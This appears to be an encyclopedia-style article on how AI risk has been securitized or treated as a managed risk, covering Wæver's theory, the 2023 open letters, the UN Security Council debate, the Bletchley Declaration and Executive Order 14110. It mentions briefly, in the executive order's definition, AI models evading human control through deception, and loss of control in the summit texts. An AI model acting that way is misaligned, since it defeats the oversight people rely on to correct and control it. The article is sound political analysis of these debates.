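# Securitization and desecuritization of AI risk in international politics

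## What it means to turn an issue into a security matter

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures beyond normal politics. Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which people stop treating the issue as a security threat and return it to ordinary debate, budgets and lawmaking. Both terms come from the study of international relations, where the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced them in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Scholars have since used them to study migration, disease, energy supply and organised crime.

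Artificial intelligence is a recent addition to that list. Researchers and company heads have warned that AI could endanger all of humanity, while governments have also come to see it as a source of wealth and a field of rivalry with other states. The main dates in the debate are four international summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

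### Ten deaths and five deaths

A government may treat a smaller harm from a neighbouring country as more urgent than a larger one. If smoke from a power station just across the border kills ten people a year, the government complains and may demand filters or go to court, but nobody proposes a military attack on the station. If a missile from the same country lands in a border town and kills five, a military response is thinkable within the hour, and citizens would find it odd if the cabinet discussed anything else that day.

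The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, since the station kills twice as many people in its first year alone. Real cases are similar. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Yet societies take road deaths for granted, while governments since 2001 have cited terrorism to justify large surveillance programmes, the suspension of civil rights and war.

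Part of the explanation lies in what people have traditionally meant by security. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) argues that the field grew up around contests of will, in which one state tries to override another's sovereignty and the other resists. Pollution, unlike a missile attack, is generally unintentional. Wæver also takes up a suggestion from Barry Buzan, later his main collaborator, that military threats historically came first because they arrive fast, provoke outrage at foul play, and leave the loser subject to whatever the conqueror wants. A state that loses such a contest can no longer decide anything else, so the contest takes priority over all other issues. A polluting power station, however deadly, still leaves the government able to decide on matters such as schools and taxes.

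That explains why some issues are easily treated as security matters, but it doesn't permanently make any issue a security matter or prevent it from becoming one. A minister could present the smoke as slow poisoning by a hostile power, and the theory is about what happens when somebody tries to make such a case.

### Saying as doing

In the 1980s most reformers of security studies wanted to widen the subject beyond armies to include the environment, welfare and migration. Wæver thought they still assumed, like the tradition they criticised, that security is a condition that exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is better. He instead asked what a person does by using the word "security".

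Wæver drew on J. L. Austin, the British philosopher who developed the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and naming a ship changes what it is called. In the same way, on Wæver's account, a state representative who calls a development a matter of security "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

A promise can succeed or fail, but it is not true or false. Actors who say "I do" on stage, for example, are not lying, but they do not get married. Austin called the requirements for an utterance to work its felicity conditions. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that when these conditions replace truth as the test, scholars ask what the claim of a threat brings about rather than whether the threat exists.

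Securitization theory describes how a threat came to be accepted and does not judge whether it is real. Newcomers misread the theory most often on this point. The missile in the example is real, but it became a security matter only because some people called it an attack on the nation and others agreed. The ten deaths from the smoke are just as real, though there was no such agreement about them. Someone who expects advanced AI systems to end human life and someone who finds the idea absurd could both use the theory and reach the same conclusion about whether a given government has securitized AI risk. They would need other evidence to settle their disagreement about the danger.

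### The parts of a move

The fullest statement of the theory is *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, which gave the Copenhagen School its name. *Security* gives each part of the process a label, and the power station example can illustrate each one.

The interior minister of the downwind country tells parliament that the neighbour is slowly killing the nation, and that the nation will soon be gone unless the air force is allowed to destroy the station this month. The minister is the securitizing actor. The nation is the referent object, the thing said to be in danger and entitled to survive. The air strike is the extraordinary measure, a step that normal politics would not allow. Parliament is the audience, whose acceptance the minister needs.

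So far the minister has made only a securitizing move. If the members dismiss the threat, it remains a move. It becomes securitization when they accept both the threat and the need to step outside the usual rules. McDonald shows in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008) that Wæver's 1995 chapter located securitization in the utterance itself, whereas the 1998 book made it depend on an audience's consent.

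An audience can accept a securitizing move without anyone carrying out the emergency measure. Buzan and his co-authors require only that the argument "just gain enough resonance for a platform" from which emergency steps could be legitimate. This threshold is lower and vaguer than many readers expect. A parliament that authorises a strike to stop smoke pollution, for example, has securitized the smoke even if a minister later settles for filters.

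*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* places issues on a scale. An issue is non-political when the state takes no interest in it, as with smoke pollution before doctors count the deaths it causes. It becomes political when it enters public policy, as when newspapers publish the death figures, parties argue over them, and a ministry pays for filters. It is securitized when those handling it are allowed to go beyond what Critical Legal Thinking, quoting the book, calls "the established rules of the game". Issues can move along this scale in both directions. Later scholars added riskification, in which officials manage the conditions that could lead to long-term harm without naming an enemy to defeat.

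Wæver thought it better to stop treating issues as threats where possible, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" He described security as a situation with a threat and a response to it, and insecurity as a threat with no response, so in both cases people are already thinking in terms of threats. Calling something a security problem gives more power to those who already hold it, since they decide what counts as one, and encourages people to look for an enemy abroad. Some critics reply that certain dangers, including the climate crisis, are grave enough to need the mobilisation that securitization brings. The theory can describe the process correctly whichever side is right.

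### What helps a move succeed, and how one failed

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde list three facilitating conditions, which make acceptance of a security claim more likely but do not guarantee it. The first is the form of the claim, which must follow what they call the grammar of security by presenting the issue as urgent, as a threat to survival, and as a priority over everything else. A speech that only calls particulate levels regrettable does not meet this condition. The second is the speaker's standing. A defence minister starts with an advantage over a lung specialist, even if the specialist knows more about smoke. The third is the nature of the alleged threat. Tanks massing at a border remind people of past wars, while a chimney usually has no such associations.

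Stritzel finds the third condition awkward because the theory holds that threats are made through language, yet the book's phrase "features of the alleged threats" suggests that tanks have an effect apart from what anyone says about them. Wæver later redefined the condition as what people have historically considered threatening. This is more consistent, but it brings history and public memory into a theory that began with the utterance.

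Wæver's main example of a failed attempt to invoke security is the collapse of Communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the governments there had treated unwelcome change as a danger to the state, and they could suppress it with police and, in the last resort, their allies' tanks. Dissidents and Western diplomats therefore tried to keep their demands modest enough that a regime would not call them a security threat. This stopped working for the regimes once economic failure had weakened the elites' belief in their own account of the world. When the crisis came, nobody wanted to be the one to issue the call to order. Wæver reads this as a speech act that failed from within, among the people who were supposed to believe it. He admits that, in retrospect, this should not have surprised an analyst of speech acts, "although it did".

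The episode also shows the risk of making a securitizing move. A speaker who claims that survival is at stake and fails to persuade the audience loses more than that one issue. Officials therefore have a reason to be cautious whether or not they believe in the threat.

### Does the act do the work, or the setting?

Scholars have since disagreed about what causes a securitization. One camp, usually called philosophical, attributes it to the speech act itself, while the other, called sociological, attributes it to context, audience and practice. Stritzel, who calls these positions internalist and externalist, traces the disagreement to the founding texts and finds both positions on a single page of the 1998 book, which describes securitization both as a process of building a shared understanding and as an utterance that "is the act".

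*Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori 2025) is the most careful recent defence of the first view. It relies on Austin's distinction between what a person does *in* saying something (the illocutionary act) and what happens *by* saying it (the perlocutionary act). A debtor who says "I will pay you on Friday" makes a promise in saying it, and may or may not calm the creditor by saying it. The creditor's mood is a natural effect that nobody can settle in advance, but the debtor is bound either way, because convention attaches an obligation to those words.

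Vuori groups securitization with promising, as an act that changes rights and duties. It changes what the government may do and what citizens must put up with. Vuori borrows a formula from the American philosopher John Searle, in which an object X has the status Y and can therefore perform the function F in a context C. If X is a station and Y is "security threat", then F is the permission to strike, which holds in a context C such as a parliament in emergency session. Deterrence works differently because no form of words deters by convention. The adversary must actually hold back out of fear.

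Changed behaviour cannot be the test of a securitization, because the new rights may exist before anybody uses them, and a failed attempt can have effects too. For example, a minister caught exaggerating a threat will face a more suspicious parliament next time. The speaker is responsible for a securitization if the speech produced it, but nobody in particular is responsible if circumstances did. This is Wæver's main reason for refusing to reduce the act to its social causes.

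Scholars on the sociological side reply that audiences can receive the same words very differently. In *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka review a decade of case studies and conclude that the audience is essential to the theory but among its least developed ideas. There may be several audiences, each with its own expectations. Mark Salter, one of the scholars they discuss, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings. Their clearest example is Paul Roe's study of Britain before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Parliament's formal agreement was enough for Tony Blair, then prime minister, to go to war without the public's moral support.

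Stritzel's own example is organised crime in the United States. Politicians cast it as a national menace between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, after Hollywood had already established the image of the gangster with his suit, Thompson gun and Italian accent. The Federal Bureau of Narcotics did much to present organised crime as a threat, but it stayed in the background and controlled the flow of information. Someone who studied only speeches would miss the role of both the films and the bureau. Scholars of the Paris School (unrelated to the Paris summit) go further and look for securitization more in officials' daily routines than in their announcements.

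The two camps therefore collect different evidence. Vuori's approach calls for the texts of speeches, resolutions and laws, and for a comparison of who was entitled to do what before and after. Balzacq and his co-authors would add votes, opinion polls, the standing of the speakers, the images already in circulation, and the instruments officials use, such as databases. If a parliament authorises the strike on the station but the public is indifferent and the aircraft stay on the ground, this is a securitization on Vuori's reading because the permission exists. On the sociological reading, it is a securitization with a formal mandate and little moral support, and the interesting question is why that support was missing. If a border force quietly begins to register every employee of the station as a suspect without anyone making a speech, the sociological camp can study the practice, but the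 philosophical camp has few texts to analyse.

The two camps are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Vuori accepts that the new powers work only when others recognise them. A transcript can show that somebody made a securitizing move, but not whether the audience recognised those powers, so judging the move's success requires looking at the people who heard it. The sociological camp has its own weakness. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka concede that nobody has settled what counts as acceptance, and that the literature concentrates heavily on moves that succeeded. With so few failures for comparison, almost any feature of the setting can look like a cause of success.

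### Four questions

A claim that an issue "has been securitized" is hard to check. The theory provides four questions for doing so: who speaks, what is to be protected, what exceptional measure the speaker asks for, and who accepts it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a student textbook chapter, lists only three: security for whom, from what and by whom. That version omits the measure and the acceptance, which distinguish a securitization from a speech that only raises alarm.

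The speaker is usually a minister or another member of an elite, because their position gives the claim weight, but the 1998 definition does not require the speaker to hold office. Wæver insisted in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state and that "global security" had no tradition behind it. Three years later, he and his co-authors allowed the referent object, the thing to be protected, to be as large as the planetary climate. This choice matters greatly for AI because a threat to one state points towards a rival, while a threat to humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization, involves no opposing government.

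Asking what measures a government seeks separates rhetoric from policy. A government that speaks of extinction and then funds a research institute is still acting within normal politics. Secrecy, emergency powers and bans are more likely to count as exceptional measures. But a measure's legal form can be misleading, because ordinary laws can also have exceptional effects. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite work by Basaran showing that states have used such laws to create exceptional spaces, such as the waiting zones inside airports.

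Acceptance needs the most care, and the Iraq case is a good guide. Ori Wertman and Christian Kaunert, in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), distinguish a legal audience, whose assent the state's rules require, from a political audience, which matters because the speaker or the audience itself believes it does. An answer to the fourth question should specify which of these audiences agreed, and to what. It may also have to be a matter of degree. Georgios Karyotis and colleagues, whose scheme Vuori discusses, grade outcomes in five steps: overwhelming failure, precarious success, conflicted success, durable success and overwhelming success. When the thing to be protected is humanity, the audience is harder to identify. Buzan and Wæver came to think that identifying it may be impossible in such cases, and no single legislature could give the formal consent that Parliament gave Blair.

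## Who raised the alarm about AI in 2023, and who accepted it

Most of the people who warned governments in 2023 that AI might end human life were computer scientists, staff of two American nonprofits, and heads of companies building the most capable systems. They held no public office, so the effect of their warning depended on whether ministers, diplomats and the public accepted it.

### A letter with a demand, then a sentence without one

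On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. By 5 May 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

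The letter has all the parts of a securitizing move. The signatories described a threat, "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people, and named what was in danger, human control of civilization. They asked laboratories to pause, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. They also argued that the matter was urgent, replying "That point is now" to OpenAI's statement that at some point developers might need to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models.

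The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the proposed pause covered neither all AI research nor systems already on the market. Much of the rest of the letter, such as its calls for auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research, belongs to normal politics. A government order to stop lawful research goes beyond that, and the signatories had to cite unusual precedents, including human cloning and eugenics. The securitizing move was complete, but it failed, as the laboratories kept training and no government imposed a moratorium.

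In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award with Bengio, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of those three executives appears among the prominent signatories of the March letter, which had demanded a pause in AI development, a demand the May statement did not repeat.

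### Twenty-two words

The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Extinction is the gravest possible threat, and readers know that humanity's survival is at stake even though the word "humanity" is missing. The threat comes from AI, but it has no hostile power behind it and no date by which it might arrive.

The measure is much harder to identify. "Mitigating" comes from risk management, where people reduce a danger they expect to keep living with. "Should be" leaves open who has to act. Even "a global priority" is weaker than the grammar of security requires, because the signatories placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", not above them.

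The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war is the most persuasive part of the May 2023 statement on AI risk. It ties AI to things people already feared, and they had just lived through a pandemic. But states have handled pandemics largely through health ministries, and nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and a great deal of secrecy, so two people could sign the statement while wanting opposite policies. A minister who agreed with every word could fund a research institute or close data centres, and either would count as mitigation.

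The organisers had reasons to leave out an exceptional measure. In the preamble they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion". Their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, said the aim was to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas people treat as respectable in politics. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, still class the sentence as a macrosecuritization. By the four questions it is an incomplete securitizing move, because it has a threat and an object to protect but no exceptional measure for an audience to approve.

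### Why heads of government listened

Securitization theory would give a defence minister the advantage over a scientist as a speaker. In 2023 politicians borrowed the scientists' authority instead.

The credentials of those who raised the alarm help explain why others accepted it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included three Turing Award winners and the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, and Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the idea of existential risk from AI, accept that such names gave the idea considerable legitimacy.

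The companies had knowledge of their own systems that the professors lacked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told diplomats in July that companies had an information advantage over governments because no standards existed for testing the most advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. To judge the danger, governments therefore had to start by asking companies they might later need to restrain.

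AI developers' warnings were also more credible because the developers seemed to be speaking against their own interest. A chemical company that calls its product deadly is more believable than a campaigner who does so. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, relied on this credibility when he said that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of existential risks. So did Sunak, who argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks.

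Sunak also met the company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the one-sentence statement came out. The joint text in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The measures they discussed were safety practices, voluntary action by the laboratories and international collaboration. The executives also agreed to work with a new government taskforce that had £100 million in start-up funding.

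### The extinction warning in official speeches

Heads of government were the first audience for the warning and then repeated it themselves. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence warning of extinction from AI to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and for a scientific panel like the one on climate change. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's public supercomputers, an offer that would have seemed strange to members of the parliament if they had believed extinction was close.

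Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), then immediately said that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". He added that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. He also promised £100 million to speed up the use of AI against incurable diseases, the same amount the safety taskforce had received.

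Officials acted on the alarm more than these speeches suggest. The British government took what Sunak called the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Its taskforce recruited well-known researchers and obtained privileged access to the companies' models. But this access depended on the companies' consent, and Sunak did not seek the power to compel them.

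### The Security Council hears the case

On 18 July Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI. Security Council Report (2023), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described the debate as part of a wider British campaign that would lead to the summit in the autumn. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, so putting a subject on its agenda already suggests that the subject is a security issue.

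According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed both the March letter and the May statement, said that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". Clark, the other expert speaker, discussed misuse and unpredictable behaviour but did not mention extinction. Guterres supported calls for a new UN body to monitor and govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of its models.

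The fifteen members responded very differently. Mozambique's delegate supported an intergovernmental treaty if "credible evidence" of an existential risk emerged. This conditional acceptance was the closest any member came to the scientists' position. The United Arab Emirates warned against rules that would hold back innovation. The American delegate discussed disinformation, cyberattacks, bias and human rights, but did not mention extinction.

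Two Council members rejected the framing of AI as a security issue. Brazil's delegate argued that AI had developed mainly as a civilian technology and that the Council should be careful "not to overly securitize the topic". Diplomats rarely use securitization theory's own vocabulary during the process it describes. He preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Russia's delegate called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and expected expert discussion to take years. He said he had put the question to an AI system, read out its list of three threats to international security, and told the Council that the system agreed with him.

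China was more receptive to the alarm than Russia. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that humankind must have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" and that AI must not run away from people like a wild horse. In the same speech, he accused certain developed countries of obstructing the technological progress of others. Beijing could agree that AI posed a common danger while rejecting Washington's way of dealing with it. The meeting ended without a decision.

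### What the governments signed at Bletchley

At Bletchley Park on 1 November, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China signed. Russia was not represented.

The Bletchley Declaration's first sentence is about AI's "enormous global opportunities". Three paragraphs later, the governments warn that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Catastrophic harm does not necessarily mean extinction, and the words "extinction", "existential" and "humanity" do not appear in the text, although the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk had been public for five months and the UK, the summit's host, had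 quoted it a week before.

The governments also softened the language on loss of control. In his October speech, Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control of AI completely, but the agreed wording was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase is broad enough to cover both a machine takeover and a customer-service chatbot that ignores its instructions.

The governments were just as unclear about what needed protection. They listed human rights, privacy, fairness and the good of all, but did not say that any of these faced destruction. They said that cybersecurity and biotechnology worried them most, and called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them.

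The governments resolved to build a shared scientific view of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ. They encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans and called for proportionate, "pro-innovation" rules. No state took on a binding duty or gained a new right.

Several politicians used stronger words at the summit than they had been willing to sign. Castro's hostile article *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* cites Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, warning of threats that "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, comparing AI to the hole in the ozone layer. Speeches could go further because they committed only the speaker, while the Declaration needed the agreement of 28 countries.

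China's acceptance also did not extend to the second day's agreement, in which a smaller group committed to cooperate on testing models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak credited the deal to "like-minded governments", which suggests that the organisers had not sought China's participation. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that Beijing refused.

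### Legislators and the public

No legislature voted on whether AI threatened human survival. After the summit, British ministers reported its results in a statement that Parliament published. The European Parliament was already working on the AI Act when von der Leyen quoted the extinction sentence. In the United States, one member of Congress, Ted Lieu, signed it. The clearest legislative response came a year later in California, where lawmakers passed a bill co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have used ordinary legal measures, requiring safety tests for the largest models and making developers liable for catastrophic harm. The governor stopped it with an ordinary veto.

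Public opinion looked more favourable. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The poll preceded the Center's statement on AI risk, so it is not evidence that the signatories persuaded anyone. More importantly, it measured belief in a threat, not acceptance of unusual steps to counter it, and someone who believes AI endangers humanity may still object to a ban on new models.

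### Did the alarm serve the industry?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives drew attention to a possible catastrophe so that documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, would look small, and so that only the makers would seem able to control their machines. This is the bluntest form of the best-known charge against the warnings. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, he compares the executives with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and chose to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. The executives' approach was, in his view, new. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating a law aimed largely at present harms, which would have cost the companies money.

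His best evidence is how executives and politicians behaved. None of the executives who signed the March letter paused their own work. He also observes that von der Leyen praised voluntary company rules shortly after quoting the extinction sentence, and says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The May meeting at Downing Street also fits his account, since the executives gained a role in the government's taskforce and took on no new obligations.

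But the failure to pause can also be explained by the race that the March signatories described, in which no laboratory could safely stop alone. Because of this race, they asked for government action if a joint pause failed. Executives would have kept training whether or not they believed the letter. The letter also made demands that an industry lobbyist would have removed, including legal liability and oversight of large computing facilities, and it said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Many of its signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. No leaders of Meta, which had as much to lose from regulation as its rivals, signed the May statement.

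Von der Leyen's speech is a weaker example than Kayser-Bril suggests. Between the sentence about extinction and the voluntary rules, she asked the parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, and she presented the companies' commitments as a temporary measure until the law took effect. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suggests that executives saw that the story was powerful and pushed ahead with it. That is plausible for some of them, but it shows only that the warning was useful to the companies, not that they invented it for that purpose.

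Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, argues that governments at Bletchley "legitimize[d]" a speculative fear and would now hesitate to fund a technology they associated with catastrophe. He thinks the alarm hurts American companies by bringing rules, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks it helps them by delaying rules. They cannot both be right about the same place and period. The record of 2023 gives Castro little support. Sunak and von der Leyen each promised more computing power for AI in the same speech in which they quoted the extinction sentence. Castro also cites the Declaration's phrase about catastrophic harm as proof that governments had endorsed an existential risk, but catastrophic harm need not be existential.

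### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Even scientists who sincerely warn of existential risk could draw attention away from people harmed by today's AI systems. Just before the summit, more than a hundred civil-society organisations complained to Sunak about the dominance of industry voices, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that some experts thought he focused too much on speculative catastrophes. Bareis and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing 81 academic articles on existential risk from AI, in which they found bold claims with thin support and little discussion of corporate power. But a review of scholars' assumptions about the future can't measure where ministers or voters direct their attention.

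Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

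This is good evidence against the simple version of the objection, which assumes that the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a summit has limited hours and a ministry has limited staff. At Bletchley, governments still addressed present harms in the text, calling bias, privacy and transparency "critically important", and Sunak's institute was to examine social harms as well as extreme ones. But the agenda for further work dealt with frontier AI. Critics can fairly say that present harms received only a paragraph, though nobody has shown that those harms would otherwise have had their own summit.

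### Attention without new powers

Within six months of the one-sentence statement in 2023, the heads of the United Nations, the European Commission and the British government had all publicly repeated its claim, and the American vice-president had gone further than any of them.

Yet the warning gave nobody a platform for emergency measures, so it was not a successful securitization even by the low standard of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. It also fails Vuori's test, since no government gained the right to halt a training run. The leaders who passed on the warning planned to respond with research, testing, voluntary agreements and laws already in progress. Sunak expressly declined to rush even ordinary regulation. The firmest new duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. Ulloa Ruiz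 and Bas Graells compare such reporting to normal practice in the aviation and drug industries.

Bengio kept his authority after a failed call to security, though such a failure is supposed to weaken the speaker's authority. He had signed the March letter, whose central demand every government ignored. In November the governments at Bletchley agreed to an international report on the science of AI risk, which Bengio would chair.

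## Treating AI as a risk to manage instead of a threat to defeat

Alarm about AI in 2023 gave governments almost no unusual powers. Climate politics had followed a similar pattern. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, talk of climate apocalypse has rarely led to exceptional measures and has mostly produced piecemeal, technical ones.

The political scientist Olaf Corry (2012) named this kind of politics "riskification" in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. Drawing on the case of climate policy, he argued that calling something a risk is a different act from calling it a threat, and that riskification is more than a failed securitization, with advantages and dangers of its own.

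### What a risk claim asks for

A threat claim is about a direct cause of harm, for example that a rival's hackers are about to use an AI model to shut down the power grid. A risk claim is about the conditions that make harm possible, such as models that find software flaws getting cheaper while grid operators take months to repair those flaws. A risk claim involves no enemy, and no victory would end the problem. The sensible response is to repair flaws faster and test new models before release, and to keep doing both.

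*Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's definition: "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". The table compares it with securitization and ordinary politics, simplifying a scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted from research on climate policy.

| | Threat claim | Risk claim | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
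| What it says | Something will destroy what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | The matter can be adjusted like any other |
| What it asks for | Defence against the threat | Better control and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What it permits | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

Scholars disagree about whether the middle column counts as securitization. Corry wanted to keep riskification and securitization separate because earlier writers had called risk "the new security", which made it hard to distinguish an emergency decree from a flood plan. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the term "risk-based securitization", while Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, place riskification on a scale between normal policymaking and full securitization. Corry's usage works better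 for AI because, under a broader definition, almost any government that has published an AI risk assessment would have securitized the subject, and the word would no longer identify anything unusual.

Precautions can also be severe. Morsut and Engen count the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as risk measures because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate, though many people would call a lockdown an exceptional measure. Measures against a risk differ from measures against a threat in the reasoning behind them and in how officials justify them, so severity is a poor guide to which kind a measure is.

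### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both kinds of claim in 25 US texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They used text-analysis software to label passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added others after a first round of reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

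"Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" appeared 383 times. Passages about regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once, so the American texts seldom presented rules as a way to deal with an enemy. "Militarization" overlapped with "adversary" 18 times, as one would expect, but it also overlapped with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times. This suggests that the vocabularies of risk and threat mix more than the theory implies.

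The main contrast Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw is between President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created to advise the president and Congress. "Regulation" accounted for 20.32 per cent of all codings in the order and 3.34 per cent in the commission's report, while "militarization" accounted for 1.60 per cent and 10.67 per cent. The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the White House treated AI mainly as a risk and the commission treated it mainly as a threat.

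The scientists' texts show that presenting AI as a risk or a threat is a separate choice from naming who is in danger. Researchers who met in Oxford, Beijing and Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of catastrophe for all of humanity, but their appeal was a case of riskification because they asked for research and international governance instead of emergency measures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a threat to the "free world" from rivals such as China in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Two of the 25 texts fit neither pattern and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

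The percentages are precise, but the sample supports only tentative conclusions. The researchers chose the texts themselves, all from one country, and report no check on whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. The documents' subjects may also explain some of the difference, since a commission on national security will naturally discuss armies and a president instructing civilian agencies will discuss rules. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, had an even higher share of "militarization", at 43.7 per cent.

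The two documents also date from different presidencies, four years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. The difference could come from the institution, the party in power or the state of the technology. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the party in power as an explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but rightly call the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders from 2020 reads more like a risk document. A word count also can't show whether anybody accepted the claims.

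### A risk policy built on a wartime law

Executive Order 14110 is also harder to classify than its vocabulary suggests. Section 4.2 imposed duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The definition's three examples of such a danger are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

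Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. No one needed permission to train a model, but companies had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and what happened when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

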